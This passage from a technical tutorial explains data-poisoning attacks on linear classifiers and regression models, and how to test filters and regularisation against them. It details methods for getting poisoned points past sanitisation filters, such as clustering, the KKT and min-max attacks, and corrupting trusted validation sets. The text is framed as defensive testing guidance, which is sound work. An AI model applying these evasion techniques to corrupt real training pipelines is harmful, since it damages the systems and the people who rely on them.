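which gives $w = m/10$ for up to 20 points. A single poisoned point keeps a loss of 1.9, while 20 copies have a loss of zero. (These points would do little harm by themselves, because ordinary inputs lack the feature. They only show how copies lower their own score.)

Koh and colleagues point out that removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy while keeping them tightly clustered.

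### Filters that leave room for damage

The two filters based on class centres are harder to manipulate this way. A small share of poisoned points can't move a class average far if each point has to stay fairly close to it. The accepted region is therefore almost fixed, but this also lets the attacker compute it in advance and search it for the most damaging points.

The region can be very large when there are many features. In a class with 5,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean point lies about $\sqrt{5000} \approx 71$ from the centre, so the threshold has to be at least roughly that high. The clean point's distance is spread over thousands of directions, but the attacker can place a poisoned point 71 units away in a single direction. If the attacker adds such points equal in number to 3% of the class, the class average moves by $0.03 \times 71/1.03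 \approx 2.1$ standard deviations in that direction.

Measuring distance along the line between the centres constrains an attacker only in that direction. Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated model of clean data would solve the problem. They note that for some distributions, including the high-dimensional normal distribution, even a perfect model can't stop an attacker from substantially shifting the data's statistics.

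### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker can cluster the poisoned points without weakening the attack. Suppose the feasible set is fixed and, for each class, convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. If some set of $m$ poisoned points makes training return parameters $\hat\theta$, then a set with total weight at most $m$ and only two distinct points, one per class, also produces $\hat\theta$.

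The proof relies on training stopping where the gradients cancel, so only the sum of the poisoned gradients matters. In an SVM, a point labeled $+1$ with a score below 1 contributes $-x$ to this sum. Two such points at $(2,3)$ and $(0,-1)$ together contribute $(-2,-2)$, the same as two copies of their midpoint $(1,1)$. The midpoint is permitted because the set of permitted points is convex, and its score is below 1 because scores are linear in $x$. Points with a score above 1 contribute nothing, so the attacker can leave them out.

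In logistic regression, the replacement is a weighted average that gives more weight to points with a larger loss. For a single weight $\theta=1$, points labeled $+1$ at $x=0$ and $x=-2$ have the same total gradient as 1.77 copies at $x=-1.28$. The replacement provably never needs more copies than there were original points, but the number may be fractional, so a real attack has to round it.

The filters based on class centres, training loss and the subspace have convex regions. The nearest-neighbour filter's region isn't convex, but a cluster of poisoned points gets past it anyway. The theorem assumes a fixed region, while real filters refit to the poisoned data, but Koh and colleagues argue that clustering usually shifts the region in the attacker's favour. For an SVM with $k$ classes, the corresponding number of distinct points is $k(k-1)$, which is 90 for ten digits.

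### Three ways to approximate the best attack

With a filter, the attacker's bilevel problem gains the constraint that every poisoned point must lie in $\mathcal{F}_\beta$. Koh and colleagues simplify this problem in all three of their attacks by assuming that the filter removes no clean points. This assumption can understate the damage, since an attacker might deliberately make the filter discard useful examples.

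The **influence attack** follows the hypergradient and projects the points back into the accepted region after every step. It moves only two distinct points, so each step takes much less computation than moving 124 would. It also uses a smoothed hinge loss, because the second derivative of the ordinary hinge loss is zero almost everywhere. The attack is still a local search, so it can stop at a poor solution.

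The **KKT attack** fixes target parameters $\theta^*$ and looks for points that cancel the gradient there. Let $g$ be the average clean gradient at $\theta^*$, and let $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ be the amounts of poisoned data with each label relative to the clean data. For an SVM, the attack minimises

$$\|g - \epsilon_+x_+ + \epsilon_-x_- + \lambda\theta^*\|_2^2$$

over the two points $x_+$ and $x_-$. With $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ fixed this is a convex problem, so the attacker solves it for several ratios of the two labels and keeps the best result.

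To get a target, the attacker flips the labels of test examples and selects among them using a cutoff on their loss under the clean model. The attacker then adds copies of the selected examples to the clean data and trains a model on the result. Varying the cutoff and the number of copies produced 99 candidate targets on Enron, of which 48 remained after pruning.

Target parameters also help the attacker evade the loss filter. If the attack works, the defender's model will be close to $\theta^*$, so the attacker can require each poisoned point to have a low loss at $\theta^*$. The influence attack does not use target parameters, and requiring a low loss under the current model instead would keep the points from moving that model very far.

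The **min-max attack** replaces the test loss with the training loss on the combined data. This is reasonable if test and training data come from the same distribution, since losses are never negative and the combined loss therefore limits the clean loss from above. The attacker and the training procedure now optimise the same function in opposite directions, which for a convex loss leads to

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac{\lambda(1+\epsilon)}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\mathcal{D}_c}\ell(\theta;x,y) + \epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}_\beta}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right].$$

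The attack alternates between finding the permitted point with the highest loss and taking a training step. An earlier version chose points that the model never learned to fit, so they did little harm and the loss filter removed them. The improved version accepts only points with a low loss at the target parameters.

The table compares the attacks on the Enron dataset, with poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data. Each error is the lowest across the five filters, applied one at a time. The attacker computed the accepted region once from clean data, while the defender fitted the filter to the clean and poisoned data together.

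| Attack | Test error | Time to reach 17% | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | slow local search |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | needs good targets and a search over label ratios |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | needs test data from the same distribution |

The KKT attack ran on two processor cores, while the influence attack also used a graphics card. For more than two classes, the min-max attack is the most practical because it chooses the labels while it runs.

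Emails add a further difficulty because word counts are whole numbers and the optimised points are not. The attack rounds each value up or down at random, keeping its average the same, but this pushes points away from the centre. For example, the square of 0.5 is 0.25, but after rounding the expected square is 0.5. Over 400 such words, the squared length grows by 100 on average, which may be enough for the filter to remove the point. Koh and colleagues therefore limit the expected distance after rounding and use each rounded point two or three times. The distance limit added a few percentage points to the error on Enron.

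### What the attacks achieved

The next table gives the strongest reported results at 3% poisoning. IMDB contains film reviews that a classifier must label as positive or negative. The image results for two classes come from the influence attack, and the others come from the min-max attack.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
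| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| MNIST, ten classes | 60,000 | 784 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

With 1% poisoning, the influence attack raised the error to 13% on Enron and 5% on Dogfish. On MNIST 1–7, a proved upper bound rules out large damage at such small fractions, so the result there does not merely reflect a failure to find a stronger attack.

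Some filters were much more useful than others. Limiting each point's distance to its class centre was essential, because without a limit the attacker could change the model arbitrarily. Limiting the distance along the line between centres reduced the damage by a few percentage points on every dataset. This filter mattered most on the images. Without it, 1% poisoning produced an error of 4% on MNIST 1–7. The loss filter reduced the damage on Enron by a few percentage points, partly because rounding sometimes gave a poisoned point a high loss. The subspace and nearest-neighbour filters added almost nothing.

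Older attacks raised the error much less against the same filters. A basic hypergradient attack, similar to Biggio and colleagues' but with projection into the accepted region, never raised the error on Enron above 10%. The earlier min-max attack, even with the improved rounding, reached 10.0% against the loss filter, compared with 23.7% for the new version. Label flips were also significantly weaker. An error of 10% is still more than three times the clean error, but a defender who tested only with the older attacks would have missed most of the possible damage.

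Even the new attacks can do much less damage than the worst case. In one test on MNIST 1–7, Koh and colleagues raised the amount of poisoned data to 30% of the clean data. The influence attack increased the error by 1.1 percentage points with a fixed region and by 7.5 points when it updated the region after each step. An older, specialised attack by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) increased it by 39 points. With this much poisoned data, an attacker can move the class centres far enough to disable the filter based on the line between them, but the influence attack did this poorly.

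Knowing the training procedure mattered most for getting past the loss filter. When the defender replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss, or made one pass over the data instead of training to convergence, all three attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter now reduced the damage significantly. A more careful attacker could allow for this by choosing points with an even lower loss.

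These results cover only linear models, and the attacks assume that training finds the global minimum, which is doubtful for neural networks. The attacker also uses the test set to choose step sizes and targets. This may inflate the damage, particularly on Enron, which has more features than training examples. All the filters are automated, so the results don't cover pipelines with human review. The experiments also don't measure the filters' combined effect. The KKT and min-max points had to satisfy three of the filters at once and relied on clustering to get past the other two, so combining filters might help less than hoped.

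### Fitting the filter to trusted data

A filter fitted only to a trusted set avoids the problem with clusters, because poisoned points no longer count as one another's neighbours. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this idea with five kinds of outlier score in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018). They fitted a separate filter for each class and set its threshold to keep a chosen percentage of clean points. A point with a flipped label is then compared with examples of its new class, so its score depends on the label.

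The table gives test errors in per cent for a version of the fifth-nearest-neighbour filter. The attack added points equal in number to 20% of the clean training data. The attacker used hypergradients to choose these points and had perfect knowledge of the learning algorithm and training data.

| Dataset | Filter | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | none | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Spambase | keeps 99% of clean points | 11.4 | 11.4 |
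| Spambase | keeps 90% of clean points | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| MNIST 7 or 1 | none | 3.7 | 39.1 |
| MNIST 7 or 1 | keeps 99% of clean points | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| MNIST 7 or 1 | keeps 90% of clean points | 4.4 | 7.9 |

On Spambase, the error with the filter was the same at every poisoning fraction, which suggests that the filter removed every poisoned point. But the attack did not take the filter into account. The poisoned points only had to have valid feature values, and most ended up far from the real emails.

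Without a filter, random label flips produced an error of 18.0% on Spambase, less than the optimised attack did. With a similar filter, they produced an error of 14.9%, while the optimised attack produced only 11.6%. The ranking reversed because flipped examples look more like genuine ones. The optimised attack was therefore not the worst case for the filtered pipeline, and an attack optimised within the region the filter accepts might do more damage than either. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between damage and detectability and recommend accounting for it in future attacks.

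The size of the trusted set also matters. In these experiments it was as large as the training set, with 200 emails for Spambase and 800 images for MNIST. A model trained only on the trusted set should therefore have about the same error as one trained on a clean training set, roughly 11.2% on Spambase and 3.7% on MNIST. On MNIST, that would be much lower than the 7.0% error that remained after filtering. Filtering makes more sense when there is far more untrusted data than trusted data, so a tester should examine that case.

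A trusted set has to be clean to be useful. Han and colleagues cite experiments by Zeng and colleagues (2023) in which five defences that relied on trusted data failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. In the same work, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images with slightly altered pixels and correct labels.

### A recent filter that compares data with verified examples

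SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues published in 2026, tries to make better use of a small number of inspected examples. Its verified set contains poisoned examples as well as clean ones. A neural network trained on a separate dataset turns each image into a feature vector. For each unverified image $i$, the filter estimates the probability that it is poisoned as

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}},$$

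where $j$ runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The scale $\tau$ determines how much more weight the closest images get. The filter removes image $i$ if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5.

The default verified set for CIFAR-10 has 20 clean images (two from each class) and two poisoned ones. If an image has similarity $a$ to both poisoned examples and $b$ to all the clean ones, the filter removes it when $2e^{\tau a} \geq 20e^{\tau b}$. This is equivalent to $a-b \geq (\ln 10)/\tau$, which is about 0.18 when $\tau = 13$.

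In tests with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. The targeted attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Another filter, EPIC, also limited one of these attacks to 5% but discarded about 20,000 images. A test therefore has to report how much data a filter removes as well as whether the attack fails.

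Three of these attacks targeted single images and the other four planted backdoors, all without changing the original labels. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the pipeline would handle an indiscriminate attacker, who wants to raise the overall error. Han and colleagues also didn't test an adaptive attack, though they describe two ways one might work. The attacker could make poisoned images more similar to clean ones, or make them less similar to each other, so that the verified examples reveal less about the rest. They argue that hiding the feature extractor and the verified set would make the first approach harder but wouldn't prevent the second.

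Under the two-point theorem, two sets of points with the same label have the same effect on an SVM if they have the same number of points and the same average, and every point scores below 1. The attacker can therefore replace a cluster with varied points around it that have the same average. But if the most damaging position is at the edge of the feasible set, there may be no room to spread points around it, and the attacker would have to accept a less damaging average. An adaptive test would have to measure how much damage remains.

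Assembling the verified set of 22 images may also require inspecting many more than 22. If 1% of the data are poisoned, an inspector choosing images at random must examine about 200 on average to encounter two poisoned ones. An inspector who misses 86% of poisoned images must examine about 1,400 to recognise two.

### A procedure for testing a filter

Of the filter tests discussed so far, only those by Koh and colleagues used indiscriminate attacks designed to get past the filters. A tester can build on their approach as follows.

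1. Record the score, the removal rate and the data used to fit the filter. Check whether the score depends on the label, since a filter that ignores labels can't detect a plain flip.
2. Run the pipeline on clean data with and without the filter, at several removal rates. If there is a trusted set, also train a model on that set alone.
3. Try random label flips and an optimised attack that ignores the filter. These tests show whether the filter works at all, but passing them says little about a better-prepared attacker.
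4. Add tight clusters of poisoned points, with and without a little noise.
5. Compute the accepted region, search for damaging points inside it, then run the full pipeline with the filter refitted to the mixture. Update the region and repeat, especially at large poisoning fractions. The KKT and min-max attacks are quick enough to try with many targets on linear models.
6. Count how many poisoned points survive. If the filter removes most of them, repeat the search with a stricter threshold than the defender's, because refitting or rounding may have pushed the points just outside the region.
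7. Look at the clean points the filter removed. If they include many useful examples, test an attack that tries to increase these losses, which the attacks by Koh and colleagues don't do.
8. Report the highest error found at each poisoning fraction and removal rate, along with the error when there is no attack.

Testers should pay more attention to the harm a filter does when there is no attack, since most pipelines probably spend most of their time in that state. A filter set to remove 5% of the data does so even if all of it is clean. Testers should also check the error on small groups separately, because the average can hide harm to them. If the filter removes most emails in a rare language, the classifier may become much worse at handling such emails while the overall error hardly changes.

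If SAGE's verified set contains no poisoned examples, every $\hat g_i$ is zero and the filter removes nothing. Training therefore loses no clean data, but it also has no protection until someone finds a poisoned example.

When an attack happens only some of the time, the operator can compare the two costs directly. If a filter adds $c$ percentage points of error without an attack and prevents $b$ points with one, it lowers the average error when the probability of an attack is above

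$$\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

For the MNIST filter that keeps 90% of clean points, $c = 0.7$ and $b = 39.1 - 7.9 = 31.2$, so filtering lowers expected error if the chance of an attack is above about 2%. But this $b$ comes from an attack that wasn't designed to evade the filter. If the filter prevented only 2 points of error against an adaptive attack, the chance of an attack would have to be above 26%.

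## Testing a pipeline that learns its hyperparameters

After filtering, most pipelines choose a penalty weight before they train the final model. A defender who chooses the weight after the poisoned data arrive can adjust it in response to the attack, so a test that omits this adjustment does not evaluate the real pipeline.

### A test in which the defender can't respond

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three linear methods that share a squared-error loss but differ in their penalty. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the model's weights (an L2 penalty). LASSO penalises their absolute values (an L1 penalty), which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features. The elastic net combines the two penalties. The task was to recognise malicious PDF files from the counts of 114 keywords.

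Each run had 300 training files and 5,000 test files, and the attacker added up to 75 poisoned files, or 20% of the resulting training set. At that level, LASSO's error rate rose from about 2% to about 20%, and the other two methods did only slightly better. Attackers who used substitute data did about as much damage as those who knew the training set.

The selection of features broke down much earlier. To measure this, list the $k$ features with the largest weights before and after the attack, and let $m$ be the number on both lists. With $d$ features in total, Kuncheva's consistency index is

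$$I = \frac{md - k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

Two lists score 1 if they are identical and 0 if they overlap no more than expected by chance. For 114 keywords and $k = 30$, lists that share 20 keywords score 0.55 and lists that share about 8 score 0. Poisoning less than 5% of the training data made LASSO's choice of keywords almost random.

These results made regularisation look like poor protection, but the attack's gradient treats the penalty weight $\lambda$ as a constant. Xiao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by taking the best value from a range. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues read this as a single value used at every poisoning fraction. If so, a defender facing 75 poisoned files was still using the penalty that suited clean ones. They find that the work of Biggio, Muñoz-González and Koh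 and their colleagues also treats hyperparameters as constant. Research on defences does something similar. For example, *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) sets hyperparameters on a "pristine dataset" and then tests them with up to 20% poisoning.

Some operators tune a model once and then retrain it every week with the same settings, and a test with a fixed penalty is right for them. The tester therefore has to find out how often the operator retunes, and on which data.

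### Adding the defender's choice to the attack problem

In their 2023 work, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the defender holds a trusted set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$ and picks the $\lambda$ with the lowest loss on it. The attacker picks poisoned points that make the same loss as high as possible, and training is the inner problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{\mathcal{D}_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}}\; L(\hat\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta J(\theta; \mathcal{D}_c \cup \mathcal{D}_p, \lambda).$$

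Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the clean data that remain after the attacker has replaced some of them. The poisoned points now change both the parameters that training returns for a given $\lambda$ and the defender's choice of $\lambda$.

This minimax problem is a special case of a more general problem in which each side has its own objective. For example, an attacker might want particular errors on particular inputs while the defender still minimises the loss on the trusted set. The two objectives are exact opposites only if the attacker is indiscriminate and has seen the trusted set.

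### What a penalty can and can't repair

The three-point dataset from the tests of linear models, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, shows how much the defender's response can matter. With a penalty of $\frac{r}{2}w^2$ added to half the sum of squared errors, training returns the slope

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + r}.$$

The clean points also serve as the trusted set, so the loss the two sides fight over is $7(w-1)^2$.

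Without a penalty, adding $(3,-3)$ lowers the slope to $5/23$, as before, and adding $(3,9)$ raises it to $41/23 \approx 1.78$. Both slopes are $18/23$ away from the correct value of 1, so a test with $r = 0$ measures the same loss, 4.29, for both attacks. But a penalty affects them differently. Against $(3,9)$, the trained slope is $41/(23+r)$, and $r = 18$ restores it to 1. Against $(3,-3)$, the slope is $5/(23+r)$, which any penalty moves further from 1, so the defender's best choice is $r = 0$.

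| Choice of penalty | Loss, no attack | Loss after $(3,9)$ | Loss after $(3,-3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($r = 0$) | 0 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Fixed at $r = 18$ | 2.21 | 0 | 5.40 |
| Chosen on the trusted set | 0 | 0 | 4.29 |

Fixing $r = 18$ as a precaution gives $w = 14/32 \approx 0.44$ on clean data, which raises the loss even when nobody attacks. Choosing $r$ on the trusted set gives the lowest loss in every column. This holds in general for the loss on the trusted set, since the defender can choose any fixed value. But an attacker who knows about the trusted set can choose a point whose damage no penalty repairs, as in the spam-count example. Here that point is $(3,-3)$, and the loss stays at 4.29.

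The derivative of the loss with respect to the penalty weight tells the two attacks apart. For an L2 penalty it is

$$\frac{dL}{d\lambda} = -\hat\theta^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L,$$

by the same argument that gives the hypergradient for a poisoned point. At $r = 0$ it is about $-0.85$ after $(3,9)$, so a penalty helps, and about $+0.10$ after $(3,-3)$, so a penalty hurts. Shrinkage is useful against attacks that inflate the parameters and useless against attacks that already pull them towards zero.

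Classifiers complicate this a little, because halving every weight of a linear classifier changes none of its predictions. A penalty improves accuracy only by shrinking some weights more than others. In least squares with uncorrelated features, it multiplies each weight by $h/(h+r)$, where $h$ is the curvature of the training loss for that feature. With $r = 90$, a feature with curvature 1,000 keeps 92% of its weight and one with curvature 10 keeps 10%. Poisoned points can move the parameters furthest in directions of low curvature, such as the weights of rare words, so the penalty removes more of the attack's effect than of the real signal. (Enough poisoned points will raise the curvature in those directions too, which weakens the protection.)

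### Moving the poison and the penalty together

A defender with one penalty weight can try a grid of values, but an attacker can't do the same with poisoned images because there are too many pixel values to search. In the 2023 experiments, the attack optimised 350 images at a time, or 274,400 pixel values for MNIST and over a million for CIFAR-10. Grids also become impractical for the defender when each layer of a network has its own penalty, since trying ten values for each of three layers takes 1,000 training runs.

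Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore use reverse-mode hypergradients for both the attacker's pixels and the learner's penalty, computing them in one backward pass through training. They then update the pixels to increase the trusted-set loss and the penalty to decrease it. They update the logarithm of the penalty's weight so that the weight can't become negative.

Finding the exact solution is strongly NP-hard, and these updates can settle at a point that is good for neither the attacker nor the tester. In the three-point example, suppose the attacker's feature is fixed at 3 and the label can move between 0 and 9. A search that starts with a label of 4 and $r = 0$ has $w = 26/23$. The slope is too steep, so the attacker raises the label to make it steeper and the defender raises $r$ to flatten it. With small steps, the search reaches $(3,9)$ with $r = 18$, where $w = 1$ and the loss and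 both derivatives are 0. The search stops there, and the attack appears harmless in the test. A search that starts with a label of 2 instead ends at $(3,0)$ with $r = 0$ and a loss of 1.07.

The order of moves also matters. As written, the minimax formula has the defender commit to a penalty before the attacker chooses the poison, but in a pipeline that retunes, the poison comes first. With labels between 0 and 9, the best penalty to commit to in advance is $r = 4.5$, and the attacker can then cause a loss of 1.69 with either extreme label. If the attacker moves first, the worst loss is 1.07, because the defender can undo the effect of any label above 3. A test with $r$ fixed at 0 would give 4.29. When the two orders give different worst-case losses, as they do here, the problem has no true saddle point (a pair of choices that neither side could improve on alone), so the updates can converge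 only to local solutions.

Another shortcut in the experiments was to reach high poisoning fractions in batches. The attack optimised 350 images, froze them, reset the penalty and optimised the next 350. The first batch was therefore designed for a penalty suited to 7% poisoning and did not change when the penalty later rose.

The result of a joint search is harder to interpret than that of an ordinary attack, which can only understate the worst case. In a joint search, a weak attack still understates the damage, but a poorly chosen penalty overstates it, and the two errors may partly cancel. To remove the overstatement, a tester can freeze the final poisoned points, run the operator's actual tuning procedure on them, train the model fully, and measure its error on clean test data. A real attack could cause that test error. Several restarts with different labels and penalties reduce the understatement.

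### Experiments with a trusted set

The 2023 experiments used three tasks with two classes each, 5,000 training images and ten random splits of the data. The attacker replaced between 0% and 35% of the training set.

| Task | Trusted images | Test images | Values per image | Heavy L2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | 500 | 3,000 | 784 | 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers or pullover | 500 | 3,000 | 784 | 1,000 |
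| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or frog | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,072 | 10,000 |

For logistic regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four ways of setting the penalty: no penalty, a large fixed weight (the last column gives the L2 values), the best weight from cross-validation on clean data, and a weight learned on the trusted set during the attack. The attacker knew which one was in use and optimised a separate set of poisoned images for each.

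Under attack, the test error rose sharply both with no penalty and with a penalty weight tuned on clean data. The second result matters most for the dispute with Xiao and colleagues, because it reproduces the approach attributed to them and shows that it does badly for a reason that retuning can fix. The heavy penalty kept the error much steadier under attack but made the model underfit clean data, especially on CIFAR-10. With the learned penalty, the model was about as accurate as an unregularised one when there was no attack, and about as robust as one with the heavy penalty at high poisoning fractions. L1 and L2 penalties gave similar protection.

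The same comparison on neural networks with two hidden layers gave a similar pattern, but regularisation made a larger difference than it did for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest this is because a network's flexible decision boundary gives the attacker more to exploit. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports results for a network with 266,433 parameters, trained on 512 images to tell dogs from fish. With a very small fixed penalty, the test error reached 12% when the poisoned data amounted to 16.6% of the original training set. With a learned penalty, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once poisoning reached about 10%.

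For networks at large poisoning fractions, the learned penalty did slightly worse than the heavy fixed one. With perfect searches, the learned penalty could not have had a higher loss on the trusted set, because the defender could have chosen the heavy weight. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute the gap to the non-convex search settling on a suboptimal penalty. The gap could also mean that the attack on the heavily regularised network was too weak, in which case the heavy penalty is less robust than it looks.

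**How the learned penalty changes.** The penalty weight rose with the poisoning fraction, then levelled off. Without a penalty, poisoning made the parameters larger, so shrinkage can repair at least part of the damage. The levelling off suggests that this repair has a limit. At high poisoning fractions, the attack may be doing damage that shrinkage can't repair, like $(3,-3)$, or so many poisoned images may support the false pattern that a penalty can't remove it without also removing the real one.

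When each layer of a network had its own penalty, the penalties on the second hidden layer and the output layer rose faster than the penalty on the first hidden layer. This suggests that poisoning affects later layers more, but the evidence is indirect because the best penalty for a layer also depends on its size and the scale of its inputs. At high poisoning fractions, the effect appeared more even across layers. Separate penalties gave about the same test error as a single one, so they are more useful for showing which layers are damaged than for preventing the damage.

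**Stability of the selected features.** The consistency index fell as the poisoning fraction rose, for all three datasets and both penalties. Regularisation slowed the fall. With a learned penalty, the index generally lay between its values for no penalty and for the heavy one, because the defender was minimising the trusted-set loss even if that reduced stability. An organisation that uses the selected features for something else, such as explaining decisions to customers, should measure their stability separately, because a model may rely on different features even when its test error has hardly changed.

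**Size of the trusted set.** With a learned penalty, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a larger one gave a lower error on CIFAR-10. The attacker could also see the trusted set, so enlarging it could make the poisoned images more damaging as well as improve the defender's estimate of the right penalty. If the defender can keep the set secret, enlarging it should improve only the defender's estimate, so these results probably understate the value of collecting more trusted data.

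A trusted set of 500 images is a tenth of the training data, and one of 1,000 is a fifth. As with filters that rely on trusted data, a tester should train a model on the trusted set alone and compare it with the tuned model, especially at 35% poisoning. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention more specialised uses of trusted data, such as data hyper-cleaning, and say they chose penalties to show how much a standard technique can achieve.

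### Does stronger regularisation help the attacker?

Koh and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They took poisoned emails made for a linear SVM with regularisation strength $\lambda = 0.09$ on the Enron data and trained the defender's model with $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9. The filter removed points far from their class centre, so changing $\lambda$ did not change which emails it removed. Test error generally rose with $\lambda$. They explain that a strongly regularised model has trouble fitting both the clean and the poisoned points, and that test error rises when it fits the clean points badly. They suggest that defenders might want less regularisation than they would otherwise use.

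The three-point example shows both findings. Raising $r$ from 0 to 18 removes all the damage from $(3,9)$ but increases the loss under $(3,-3)$ from 4.29 to 5.40. Part of the 5.40 isn't due to poisoning, because $r = 18$ produces a loss of 2.21 even on clean data. Anyone who repeats the experiment on Enron should therefore also measure the error without an attack at each penalty weight.

The experimental conditions differ in several ways:

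- Koh and colleagues varied the penalty by hand to see whether an attack made for one value transfers to others, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the defender choose it on trusted data and recomputed the attack for each setting.
- The poisoned emails had to be close to the centre of their class, and some of the attacks also required them to have a low loss at the target parameters. The poisoned images only had to have valid pixel values, which leaves room for extreme points whose influence a penalty can reduce.
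- Poisoned emails made up at most 3% of the amount of clean data, while the attacker controlled up to 35% of the images.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that the different threat models rule out a direct comparison. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish using more regularisation from using trusted data to choose how much to apply. A defender who saw the error on trusted emails rise with the penalty would choose a smaller penalty.

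Over the range tested, however, choosing a smaller penalty might not have helped much against the stronger attack, min-max. It produced an error of 22% at $\lambda = 0.009$, compared with at least 23.7% at $\lambda = 0.09$, the value it was designed for. The influence attack produced an error below 10% at $\lambda = 0.009$, but its points were optimised for a penalty ten times as large, which weakens the evidence that a smaller penalty helps. An attacker who expected $\lambda = 0.009$ might have done better.

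So a learned penalty is a useful defence against unfiltered attacks that inflate the parameters, but there is little reason to expect it to help much against attacks that already have to look ordinary. Filters and penalties also interact. A larger $\lambda$ sometimes made the loss filter catch more of Koh and colleagues' poisoned emails, because the model had moved away from the one the attacker planned for. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues left the combination of regularisation and sanitisation to later work. If a pipeline has both stages, the tester has to attack them together, since their separate benefits can't be added up.

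### When the validation data are poisoned too

Many operators have no trusted set and choose hyperparameters by cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the training data into five parts, train on four, measure the loss on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as validation data. If the data contain poison, so do all the validation parts, and the defender rewards models that predict the poisoned labels.

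Adding the poisoned record $(3,9)$ to the three-point dataset gives four records, and cross-validation leaves each one out in turn. The whole number $r$ with the lowest total validation loss is 4, which gives $w = 41/27 \approx 1.52$ and a loss of 1.88 on the clean points. Cross-validation repairs some of the damage, but a trusted set would have led to $r = 18$ and repaired all of it.

When the training set contains the poisoned record $(3,-3)$, cross-validation makes things worse. When that record is left out, the other three give $w = 1$ without a penalty, and the model predicts 3 where the record has $-3$. The squared error of 36 is about two thirds of the total validation loss. A larger penalty reduces this error by pulling every prediction towards zero, so cross-validation selects the largest available $r$. As $r$ grows, $w$ approaches 0 and the loss on the clean points approaches 7,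 compared with 4.29 with no penalty.

A test with a fixed penalty can therefore overstate or understate the harm from poisoning. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call such tests overly pessimistic, and their evidence supports this for defenders who tune on trusted data. For a defender who tunes on the poisoned mixture, a fixed penalty can make the pipeline look safer than it is, because the test leaves out the attacker's influence over the hyperparameter. Koh and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ by cross-validation on clean data and note that a real defender would have only the mixture. Their error rates for Enron therefore exclude any increase or decrease in error that tuning on the mixture would cause.

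A trusted set that contains poison causes similar problems, and the attacker may not need to touch the training data. Suppose the training data are the three clean points, and the trusted set contains copies of them plus the poison point $(3,-3)$. The slope that best fits the trusted set is then $5/23$, which the defender can reach by choosing $r = 50.4$. The loss on ordinary inputs is 4.29, the same as if the attacker had put the point in the training data of an unregularised model. Adding $(3,9)$ to the trusted set instead has no effect by itself, because no penalty can push the slope above 1. But if $(3,9)$ is in the training data as well, $r = 0$ fits the corrupted trusted set best, so the defender never raises $r$ to correct the slope.

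An attacker who can corrupt only the trusted set can cause only models that some permitted penalty would produce from clean training data. A tester can find the worst of these without optimising an attack, by training on clean data at each permitted value and recording the test error. In the example, capping $r$ at 18 limits this attack to a loss of 2.21 while still allowing the full repair of $(3,9)$. This restriction is weaker when there are many hyperparameters, because they can produce a wider range of models.

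In a 2021 workshop paper, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues advise organisations that train on untrusted data to retune their hyperparameters regularly. That is sensible if the trusted set stays clean and representative. But ordinary inputs change over time, so the defender will have to add new examples to the trusted set and check each one as carefully as the originals. Otherwise, an attacker who can't reach the training data could still influence the model by poisoning the examples used for retuning.

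## Testing regression models and the defences that trim large errors

In regression, an attacker can set a false label to any number in the permitted range, whereas a label in spam filtering has only one wrong value. Under squared error, a label that is off by 10 adds a hundred times as much loss as one that is off by 1. Mean squared error (MSE) has no fixed maximum, unlike an error rate, and it depends on the units of the label. A tester should therefore report the poisoned model's MSE alongside the MSE of the clean model and of a model that predicts the same number every time.

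### Why large errors can miss the poison

The harm a false label does also depends on how far out the point lies in feature space. A point's leverage measures how strongly its label affects the model's prediction at that point. For a line through the origin it is

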